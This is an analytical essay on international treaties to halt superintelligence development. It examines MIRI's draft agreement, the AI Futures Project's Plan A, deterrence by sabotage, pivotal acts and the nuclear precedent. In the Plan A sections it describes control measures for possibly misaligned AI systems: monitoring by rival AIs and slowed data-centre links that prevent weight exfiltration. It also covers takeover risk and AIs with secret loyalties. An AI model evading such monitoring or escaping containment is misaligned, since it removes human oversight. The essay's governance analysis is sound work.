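A treaty that stopped every dangerous AI project for twenty years and then collapsed would only have postponed the danger. The first claim is that something must bring the risk down and keep it down, so whether a treaty can satisfy it depends on what happens during the halt. An exit condition is what must be true before governments can safely lift a halt on AI development. Without one, the halt would have to be permanent, and few treaties last forever.

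Three proposals are detailed enough to test: a November 2025 draft agreement by MIRI researchers, a July 2026 plan for a US–China deal, and a system of mutual threats proposed in 2025.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council, and then bring in as many other countries as possible. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and adjust the rules. The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations that go into it, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. There are three levels:

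- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must submit their code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could retrain them on a large scale.

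The treaty would make its limits hard to evade by requiring anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep their chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. That many chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a person who stayed just under the limit could train small models freely but would need a long time to train a forbidden one. One reader thought the limit was too low, and calculated that 16 chips would take almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time. MIRI's researchers prefer a wide margin because nobody knows how large a run has to be to become dangerous, and training methods keep improving.

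Members would have 120 days to find and register their chips. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. The researchers are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. To find the smaller sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, police work and whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them.

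Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would then show whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could prevent training. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

A member that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep their own intelligence operations and see everything the technical body learns.

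Limits on chips would not work for long if training methods kept improving. At the threefold yearly improvement that the draft cites, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no permission, could in a little over four years produce a model as good as one that takes a forbidden 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also restricts research into:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- ways to spread training over many small sites
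- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- more efficient AI chips

Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To enforce the restrictions, officials would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so enforcement may be feasible for mainstream research. It is much harder for unusual approaches, which might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

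States that stayed out would get no AI chips and no equipment for making them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force against its AI facilities. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger collections of chips. It would face the same penalties afterwards, so leaving would not free it from the halt. These measures may not stop a determined state. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

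### How Plan A reaches superintelligence in 2040

The nonprofit AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a scenario of what its authors think governments should do instead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, only delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

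Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes the main steps:

1. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming incidents convinces the US president that the race is out of control. The president proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.
2. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They put these chips in data centres that both countries can inspect.
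3. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI systems about as able as the best human experts. Billions of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres.
5. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy. The AI systems begin to develop superintelligence soon afterwards.

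The AI systems in step 4 might not be fully aligned, so the plan relies on preventing them from doing harm even if they try. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

Plan A permits far more than MIRI's draft. Companies could keep training and selling AI and building data centres, but they could not start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. They would also have to publish their training methods, which would help outsiders find dangers and rivals catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that life would still change very fast. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans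 have jobs by 2036–37.

All this growth would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. If the leading companies were a year away from superintelligence in 2029, by 2033 they would have so many more chips that they might be only a month away. The plan therefore lets each country destroy the other's new computing power. The chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country, or each country could build its new data centres abroad, where the other could seize them with less risk of a world war. Kokotajlo suggests Mongolia for the American data centres and Canada for the Chinese ones. If the deal failed, both sides would lose most of what they had built since signing it.

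Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, has proposed banning new data centres while letting software improve. If the deal broke down, anyone racing to build advanced AI would first have to build the chips, which takes time. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable, but points out that a better algorithm, unlike a data centre, cannot be destroyed.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan describes in detail how each country could cripple the other's computers, but hardly describes how they would settle a disagreement before doing so. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other before agreeing on a ban.

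The critique adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether someone has launched missiles, but a dangerous AI project might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. A government might also destroy its rival's chips for an unrelated reason, such as its own economy depending less on chips. A co-author of the plan replied that even a loosely structured deal would be much better than the present situation, and offered to adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. That is a fair reason to want the deal, but it doesn't explain why two rivals would trust it enough to sign, or how it would survive their first serious dispute.

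### Holding rivals back with threats

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) explains how such a system would work. Each country watches the others' most advanced AI projects. If one country's project nears a level the others consider dangerous, they threaten to sabotage it, and do so if it continues. A government that expects this has little reason to spend a fortune on such a project.

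Unlike a treaty, such threats don't require trust or a shared view of the danger. One country might fear an AI that nobody can control and another might fear American dominance, but both would have a reason to stop an American project. The threats could therefore begin long before anyone was ready to sign a treaty like MIRI's draft.

MIRI doubts that threats would be enough. Countries would have to notice a dangerous project and stop it in time, which is difficult if the project is secret or progress is fast. Sabotage could also start a war. Even if every country gave up trying to dominate the others, some might still build advanced AI for economic reasons and lose control of it. Monitoring agreements would help countries notice dangerous projects in time, but would also make the system more like a treaty.

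This kind of deterrence has no built-in end. After ten peaceful years, each country would have the same reasons to race and to threaten its rivals as at the start. Threats would also become harder to carry out as dangerous projects needed fewer chips and became easier to hide. Deterrence could still be useful if it gave countries enough time to negotiate something better or to solve alignment, but the danger would then end because of that later success rather than because of deterrence.

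### Whether MIRI's halt has an exit

MIRI's draft sets no end date. Its authors suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over many years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- A cautious, internationally monitored project exists to carry on the development.

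World leaders could add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. The draft leaves the details to them and requires the Council to hold a conference every three years to review how the agreement is working.

Some supporters of Plan A say that this is not an exit plan. In an online discussion, one of them argued that the draft would slow the research that could make it safe to lift the halt. Besides time, alignment research needs money, computing power and capable AI systems, both as assistants and as objects of study. A defender of the draft replied that the international body could approve new development once researchers had made convincing safety cases, meaning structured arguments that a particular system is safe. The defender thought that anything more specific would be "pretty fake", because people who know more should decide later. The Plan A supporter answered that once the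 body began approving new systems, the world would be following Plan A anyway.

Both sides have a point. The draft roughly describes an exit condition and names a body that could act on it, but it gives no way to meet that condition. It says that using AI to automate alignment research might work if developers were extremely careful, yet calls this an irresponsible gamble. Part of the reason is that any AI able to help enough may already be dangerous, a problem Carlsmith also raises.

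MIRI's leaders have favoured another route, making humans smarter first. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant argued that this is the obvious use for a long halt, since a much more intelligent population would have options nobody can think of today. One of the plan's authors replied that raising the intelligence of most of the world's people would take at least 30 years, and that a small group of enhanced people might build superintelligence sooner. If the 30-year estimate is right, this route needs a treaty that lasts for more than a generation.

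Plan A has a clearer route. Its exit condition is that AI systems as able as top experts help solve alignment, and the pause can continue for as long as this takes. But the plan's supporters also give three reasons why waiting would become dangerous:

- **The deal could collapse.** New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for only a few years.
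- **A secret project could catch up.** If China or the United States hid 1.5% of its computing power, the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project could reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade.
- **The technology keeps spreading.** If ordinary university computers could eventually train a dangerous AI, inspectors would have no practical way to find every project.

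The plan therefore has both an exit condition and a rough deadline, and these could conflict. In 2045 the scientists might say that alignment needs another twenty years, while the intelligence agencies say that the deal won't last another five. MIRI's draft has the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* admits in its 2026 conference version that the halt may not last as long as necessary. World leaders might then have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence and the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

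Apart from the history of arms control, the main evidence that such deals are fragile comes from wargames, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100. Most begin a few months before AI takes over AI research, with no deal in place. The players usually race, and when an incident frightens the leaders into cooperating, they usually do so too late. About ten games began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A. A supporter of the plan reported that such regimes often break down in wargames.

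These games are useful for finding ways a deal could fail, but they are weak evidence of how often one would. Ten games is a very small sample, and the players know they are in a story about AI catastrophe. But they have no real economy to lose if they sign a bad deal, so the games might make agreement look easier than it is.

### The race between safety work and collapse

The value of a treaty depends on whether people finish what they need the time for before the treaty collapses. Suppose that the treaty has a constant 3% chance of collapsing each year. It then has even odds of lasting about 23 years, since 0.97²³ is about 0.5. Suppose also that as long as the treaty holds, the safety work has a 10% chance of completion each year. If s is the yearly chance of completion and c is the yearly chance of collapse, the chance that the work finishes first is roughly

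s / (s + c) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.03) ≈ 77%.

This table gives the result for other values:

| Yearly chance that the safety work finishes | 1% yearly chance of collapse | 3% yearly chance of collapse | 10% yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 77% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 63% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% | 25% | 9% |

Only the ratio between the two rates matters, so cutting the treaty's rate of collapse to a third helps exactly as much as tripling the speed of safety work. If nobody is doing useful safety work, s is zero, and so is the chance of finishing the work before the treaty collapses, however strong the treaty is. Delay therefore helps only when someone has a plan for using it. A participant in the discussion of Plan A similarly said that the plan favours slowing down only insofar as this lets alignment research outpace the rest of AI research.

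The formula is too optimistic if the work has to go through several stages. Suppose the work can't be finished in the first ten years and has a 10% chance of being finished each year after that. The treaty has about a 74% chance of surviving the first decade, so the chance of finishing in time falls to about 57%.

The same arithmetic helps explain the disagreement between MIRI and the AI Futures Project. Suppose that MIRI's restrictions on research cut the yearly chance of completion from 10% to 5%. With a 3% yearly chance of collapse, the work finishes before a collapse 63% of the time. Plan A keeps the chance of completion at 10%, but it runs billions of very capable AI systems that might not be aligned. If these add a 3% yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance of success is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.03 + 0.03), which is also 63%. In this example, Plan A is better than MIRI's halt only if its AI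 systems add less than a 3% yearly chance of catastrophe.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He prefers the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. His main objection to a complete shutdown is that it would eventually break down, and AI development would then continue at full speed. But he says he might switch to supporting one if it turned out to be more stable and politically easier.

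A collapse also doesn't have to mean disaster, because governments might negotiate a new treaty, particularly if they had time before anyone could finish a superintelligence. MIRI's draft lets countries keep their chips, so a government that broke the agreement could restart quickly. According to the draft, rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. The draft rejects this option because it would also mean giving up the benefits of existing AI, and in the hope that good inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough.

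### The danger of permanent enforcement

One of Barten's commenters feared that whoever enforces a lasting halt could also silence dissidents. MIRI's draft acknowledges that a government could abuse a system that concentrates chips in a few places, watches training runs and keeps track of researchers, but argues that the race is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, the draft says, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give the world time to decide who should control it.

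MIRI adds that the risk of lasting tyranny depends on how a halt begins. No one can restrain a country that wins the race and then stops everyone else, but the risk seems relatively low to MIRI if many countries build the means of stopping AI together. This seems right about relations between countries, but it is less reassuring for people whose own government is one of the enforcers.

The comparison with a race also convinces only people who think someone would otherwise build superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who expects it in a hundred years, or never, would be accepting decades of surveillance to prevent a tyranny that wasn't coming. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, raised a similar worry about Plan A, which lets two governments decide which algorithms are safe and what people may use chips for. She suggested this might be a serious drawback for anyone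 who thought alignment was easy or superintelligence far away.

Kokotajlo disagreed. He argued that even if AI were easy to control, people who fear dictatorship should want to prevent intelligence explosions, because an explosion could turn a six-month lead into overwhelming power. He also thinks that publishing how companies train their models would make it much harder for a president or chief executive to give an AI secret loyalties.

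The critique of Plan A is more concerned with the privacy of ordinary users. In the scenario, most of the economy runs on AI, and nearly all AI runs in data centres that governments can monitor. A government could therefore read much of what people ask their AI systems, including how to run a business or a campaign for office. The plan lets some services guarantee that they delete users' conversations, but it caps these services worldwide at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a millionth of the limit for services without that guarantee. The critique also points out that the plan has elaborate measures to stop the United States and China from cheating each other, but nothing comparable to make either respect its own citizens' privacy.

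One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse under every alternative they had considered except a complete shutdown. The author was also willing to allow much more private use and to drop the plan's ban on new open-weight models. A third participant was not reassured, arguing that any plan that limits the enforcers' power has a nearly identical version without the limits, which the enforcers would prefer. For example, China would have little reason to insist on privacy for its users if the deal worked just as well without it.

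This last argument is hard to answer. The United States and China would watch each other's data centres closely because their own safety would depend on it. Neither has as strong a reason to protect the other's citizens. Courts, elections and public pressure inside each country would have to provide that protection, and where these are weak, a treaty would probably not replace them.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China must both agree before the Council can permanently weaken the restrictions. This protects the halt from companies that lobby to end it too soon. But either government could also refuse to agree after the danger had passed, keeping the halt in place to hold on to its new powers. The treaty could instead expire unless its members renewed it every few years, but then a single refusal could end the halt while the danger remained.

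Plan A doesn't end enforcement in 2040 either. When the AI systems get the final say over nuclear weapons, they also take over much of the work of keeping the peace. If they are aligned, this might be safer than leaving the job to governments, since they could refuse to take part in a coup. But if people are wrong about their alignment, there may be no way to take the power back, and ending the treaty this way would be more dangerous than the treaty itself.

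### How close governments are to a deal

No government has adopted anything close to these plans. MIRI's researchers judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In April 2026 MIRI said governments were mostly leaving AI development, and the key decisions about it, to the companies. The White House scheme for reviewing models was voluntary as of August. The AI Futures Project gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

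In 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, a small agreement that a larger one could build on. MIRI's draft suggests that the next steps could be a joint declaration by the two heads of state, a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on vital services such as power grids and hospitals, and hotlines between officials. None of these would limit AI training, but MIRI's researchers point out that arms control has usually grown in stages like this.

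Technology may be a smaller obstacle than politics. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that workable ways exist to check whether countries are keeping some kinds of AI agreement, and that research now could make the checks cheaper and less of a threat to countries' secrets. Detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face much greater political resistance. Kokotajlo says the equipment for monitoring data centres under Plan A would cost less than $10 billion at first, then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

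A halt also has some public support. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that developers can do so safely and controllably.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should start with its own laws and not wait for China. One of his ideas is to require the leading companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses this would slow progress by 25–50%, and he expects it to slow China too, because Chinese companies copy many of their methods from American ones. Such a law would not end the danger or even suspend it, but it would give governments practice in checking what data centres do, which both MIRI's draft and Plan A require.

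## Whether one actor would have to act alone

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both need governments to recognize the danger in time to act. People who hold the third claim think governments won't, and that the first group with a powerful aligned AI will therefore have to stop the others by itself. This is a forecast about politics and timing, separate from the moral question of whether such a group would be entitled to act.

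### How little time governments might have

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res (2022), writes that a competent worldwide collaboration would ideally steer the arrival of AGI. Since none exists, he says, the job "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". He supports modest efforts at coordination, but thinks a single global project for all AGI work is unattainable.

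Defenders of pivotal acts mean two different intervals when they say that time is short. The first is the time between the first dangerous AI and its imitators. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The second is the time between the first AI that matches the best human scientists and the point where no human can keep up, which Bensinger puts at one to five years.

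The leader's head start limits how long it can wait before stopping the others, and the time between human-level AI and something stronger limits how long governments can study human-level AI. These two periods could differ a lot. If AI stayed near the human level for ten years while twenty companies caught up, governments would have time to negotiate, and no company would be strong enough to impose anything.

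Bensinger based his estimate partly on the board game Go. He wrote that less than a year passed between when no program could beat a professional and when no professional could beat the best program. The public record suggests about fifteen months. A program first beat a professional in an even game in October 2015, and by early January 2017 its successor had won sixty online games against top players. That is still very fast, but AI may take longer to overtake scientists, because a Go program can practise against itself millions of times, while much of science has to wait for experiments.

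For the first interval, the best available evidence is the lag of roughly three to ten months between the leading closed models and the best open-weight ones. If dangerous AI spread at the same rate, imitators would arrive sooner than Yudkowsky expected. The leader might instead extend its lead. A RAND model compares rival blocs by how advanced and widely deployed their AI is, and by how much hardware and capital they have. The blocs converge under some conditions, but under others the leader's advantages reinforce each other until the followers can no longer catch up.

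Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up, each side would have too much reason to break an arms-control deal and race ahead.

But a short lead is also a problem for the third claim. A group with a six-month lead would have six months to check that its AGI was aligned, choose an act and carry it out. Anyone who thinks six months is too short for diplomacy has to explain how engineers could finish their work in that time, especially since Yudkowsky considers alignment much harder than the politics.

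### Agreements before the AI exists

Governments can act before AGI arrives. Critch hoped that companies' demonstrations would persuade influential outsiders to support regulation. Something like this happened in 2023, although nobody had planned it as a warning. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, MIRI found the public and policymakers more receptive to arguments about extinction than it had expected. At a US Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

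This is decent evidence that demonstrations can persuade outsiders, but much weaker evidence that the outsiders will then accept burdensome rules, since the White House scheme for reviewing models was still voluntary in August 2026.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher in AI governance, has proposed that rival states reach an agreement before anyone deploys advanced AI. He imagines a state that learns a rival has a more than 75% chance of being able to deploy such an AI within two years. The state could accept this, threaten the rival or negotiate. Belfield thinks major powers are unlikely to accept it. He also thinks sanctions and sabotage usually only delay a determined rival and could lead to war. He says an agreement is perhaps the "least-bad option".

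Belfield's agreement would have two main clauses. Nobody could deploy the AI until it was provably aligned, and the states would settle in advance which goals it could pursue. He expects medical research to be uncontroversial, but a goal like preventing global catastrophes might be more contentious because it could involve surveillance and interference in other countries. To make cheating harder, the computers could have locks that open only when both states give permission. Belfield is unsure whether rivals could ever trust such promises enough. He also assumes that each state knows how far along the other is.

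In the comments on Soares's post, Belfield answered Bensinger's worry that governance might need fifty years. He pointed to three arms-control agreements and concluded that states can agree on limits, with monitoring and verification, in under five years. His dates are roughly right, but the choice of cases favours him. This table adds two others:

| Agreement | Proposed, or talks began | Signed | Time taken |
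|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (Belfield's example) | August 1968 | April 1972 | 3 years 8 months |
| SALT I, on American and Soviet missiles (Belfield's example) | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months |
| New START, on American and Russian nuclear weapons (Belfield's example) | Spring 2009 | April 2010 | About 1 year |
| INF Treaty, on intermediate-range missiles | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years |
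| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9 years |

(Belfield gives New START about two years, which is right if one counts until it took effect in February 2011.)

The fast agreements were fast for reasons that may not apply to AI. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge germ-weapons programme. SALT I relied on satellites to check compliance. New START replaced START I, under which the two countries had already carried out inspections for fifteen years. The INF Treaty and START I, which introduced intrusive inspections, took six and nine years to negotiate, including a break of more than a year when the Soviet Union walked out. A treaty that put foreign inspectors into data centres would probably be more like those two.

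Belfield's own analogy also implies a longer wait than five years. In October 2022 he compared the state of AI diplomacy to early 1962, when the ideas behind nuclear arms control existed but the Cuban Missile Crisis had not yet frightened anyone into using them. SALT I came ten years later, so on that schedule the equivalent for AI would arrive in about 2032.

More recent forecasts leave less time. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought forward its estimates for an "automated coder", an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason is that AI can complete increasingly long programming tasks, measured by how long they take a person. Kokotajlo now thinks this length doubles about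 every four months.

If talks began at the start of 2027 and went as fast as New START, the two sides would sign before Kokotajlo's date. At the speed of SALT I, they would sign between his date and Lifland's, and at the speed of the INF Treaty, they would sign well after both. AI would also keep advancing during the talks. With a doubling every four months, the tasks that AI can do become eight times longer in a year, and about 180 times longer in the time it took to negotiate SALT I.

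An automated coder is not yet an AI that can destroy humanity, and an event has an even chance of coming after its median forecast date. Governments can also suspend an activity before they finish negotiating a treaty on it. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban, and the suspension lasted almost three years. Fifty years was too pessimistic, but the 2026 forecasts support Bensinger's narrower point that a slow effort to build consensus, starting only once human-level AI exists, would come too late.

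### A team within reach of its own government

A team that acted alone would probably be arrested, a political problem that Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know how to solve. He said this in an exchange with a questioner who had asked whether he expected the team to have the backing of a major government or a coalition.

Despite his remark about an emergency pact with Singapore, Yudkowsky did not think any current owner of a leading laboratory, or its local government, would knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. He accepted that the difficulty of an act includes everything the team must do before and afterwards to keep the result from collapsing. Part of his answer was that an AI able to find and destroy chips worldwide could probably destroy other things, or credibly threaten to. This would help the team resist arrest, but it would also make the team a power that no government could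 control.

The questioner doubted that Singapore could hold on to the AGI, and added that Singapore would come under enormous legal and diplomatic pressure after destroying so much of other people's property. Another participant thought others would be less inclined to threaten a country with such an ally.

The exchange exposes a weakness in the third claim. Either the team can defeat its own government, which requires an extremely powerful AI, or it has that government's support. If it has that support, at least one government has understood the danger in time, so it is no longer obvious that other governments couldn't do the same.

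A defender could answer that one government is easier to persuade than several. If each of five governments has an independent 20% chance of understanding the danger in time, the chance that at least one does is about 67%, while the chance that the United States and China both do is 4%. This is a good reason to expect some government to be alone in its concern. But the worried government might not be the one with the leading AI. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, because governments see the same accidents and listen to each other's scientists. If understanding by either of the two raised the other's chance to 80%, the chance of both understanding might be 16% or more.

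### How political ability can replace technical ability

In another online discussion, a participant asked whether the US government could already carry out a pivotal act without AGI, by using force against the factories that make advanced chips. "Sort of", answered a defender of pivotal acts, who had become relatively optimistic about acts that don't rely on AI but wanted to know what would make the government do it, how it would keep its legitimacy, and whether other powers would agree or go to war. The first participant replied that burning all GPUs does no better on any of these questions. They added that if a few decision-makers in the United States and China were convinced of the danger, they could negotiate a slowdown, which would be far better than using force.

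This suggests that an actor with more political authority could manage with a weaker AI. A laboratory with no such authority needs an AI that can overcome everyone who objects, including armies, while a government already has police, export licences and control over its own territory. If the United States, China and the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment all wanted to stop, they could enforce most of the halt with inspectors and customs officers. Less capable AI is also easier to align, so each gain in political support makes the technical problem easier.

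Yudkowsky's claim that there are no "pivotal weak acts" looks less general in this light. In *AGI Ruin*, he asks for an act that a safe, weak AI could perform but that people couldn't simply carry out today, which he says is because other actors of about the same strength oppose it. He therefore assumes that this opposition continues. If those actors changed their minds, a weak AI might be enough, or no AI might be needed. He allows for this in his own list, where he writes that a promise by the main developers to hold back would only delay the time limit, but a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove it.

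A participant in another discussion argued that pivotal acts aren't inherently unilateral, and that AI could provide the tools for a more reliable international moratorium. For example, if better detectors let each government check what a foreign data centre was doing without learning its secrets, governments could reach a deal with less trust.

Political and technical work can only partly replace each other, because inspections can't align a superintelligence and even a brilliant alignment result won't win a parliament's support. But if the political problem is easier, as Yudkowsky thinks, it makes sense to put more effort into politics.

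### One state, a coalition, or a coalition against outsiders

There are at least three cases between one laboratory acting alone and the whole world agreeing, and the strength of the third claim differs in each.

A state could take over its country's leading AI project. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the US pursue AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A democratic government would have more authority than a company to decide what to do with the result, at least over its own citizens. But it would still be one actor imposing its will on everybody else, including countries with nuclear weapons. The third claim would therefore still hold, except that the actor would be a state with an army instead of a laboratory.

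A coalition of rivals is harder to fit into the claim. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a halt on superintelligence to military alliances between enemies against a worse one. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. Britain and the United States allied with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its yearly economic output, so states can evidently make enormous sacrifices when they feel threatened enough.

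The comparison is weak partly because in nearly all of the essay's examples the enemy was already attacking or plainly about to, while the first unmistakable attack by a superintelligence might leave no chance to respond. MIRI acknowledges the objection that the threat is neither clear nor external, but expects it to become clearer. Coalitions also tend to break up once the enemy is gone. China's Nationalists and Communists, for example, returned to full civil war within a year of Japan's surrender. A halt might have to last for decades, and if it worked, its participants would see less and less reason to continue it.

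In the third case, the coalition forces outsiders to comply. MIRI argues in its essay that the coalition would have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods, because some companies and states would find the prize too tempting to be deterred by threats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore allows its members to use force against outsiders as a last resort.

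The third claim combines two conditions, "one actor" and "without the consent of the others", and a coalition that coerces outsiders meets only the second. A defender may well be right that somebody will have to stop a few holdouts against their will, but that doesn't show that a single laboratory or state has to do it.

Who is in the coalition matters more than its size. If ninety small countries signed but the United States or China refused, the coalition could not safely coerce the holdout. If those two agreed and brought in the countries that supply the chip industry, most outsiders would have no independent way to get enough chips. Belfield's plan reflects this by having the major states agree before anyone turns to smaller countries and companies.

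### The atomic bomb as a test

People had nearly the same argument after 1945. Many scientists warned that other countries would soon build the bomb too, and that an arms race would probably end in a catastrophic war. Albert Einstein concluded that only a world government could prevent such a war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Some American officers and scientists, among them the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had many bombs.

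These positions match the three claims fairly well. Einstein thought something decisive had to end the danger, but wanted governments to do it together. Those who favoured a preventive war thought one country had to do it while it still could.

The United States did try for an agreement. An official report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own or control uranium mines and every other dangerous stage of production. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, adding that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without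 them.

The Baruch Plan failed largely because the two sides couldn't agree on what should happen first, and an AI treaty could fail the same way. The leader wants to keep its advantage until it trusts the controls, and the follower won't accept controls that keep it in second place. This is less of an obstacle if the leader is only a few months ahead, because it has less to give up.

No world government or preventive war followed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test and about four years before the date American intelligence considered most likely. The United States had a longer lead than most defenders of pivotal acts expect an AI laboratory to have, and a powerful reason to use it, but it did not act alone. Morality and public opinion probably played a part, as did a lack of means. The United States had fewer than a dozen bombs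 in mid-1946 and could hardly have stopped Soviet science for good without occupying the country.

Deterrence followed, and so did a series of treaties. People who favour an AI halt now cite those treaties as precedents, as in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

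On one reading, this history refutes the demand for a decisive end. Intelligent people were sure that only a single authority could save the world from destruction. No such authority was established, and the world has not been destroyed. A preventive war would have killed millions of people to avoid a catastrophe that has not happened so far.

On the other reading, the danger never ended and people have been lucky. If the risk of nuclear war were a constant 1% a year, the chance of going 81 years without one would be about 44%, so the record would not be very surprising at that rate. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 92%. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. The Cuban Missile Crisis came close to war, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired this year.

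Both readings can be correct because they concern different claims. The nuclear danger persists, so the first claim's requirement remains unmet. But humanity has got through eight decades without one country disarming the others. That is modest evidence against the third claim, since it comes from a single case and only survivors can look back on it.

AI differs from the bomb in ways that mostly make muddling through harder:

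- Deterrence works because a government that has bombs can decide not to use them. The builder of a misaligned AI may lose control of it without having decided anything.
- Making a bomb still takes scarce uranium or plutonium and large plants. The computing needed for a given level of AI falls every year, and anyone can copy a finished model.
- The whole world saw what happened to Hiroshima. AI might give no comparable warning before it was too late to respond.
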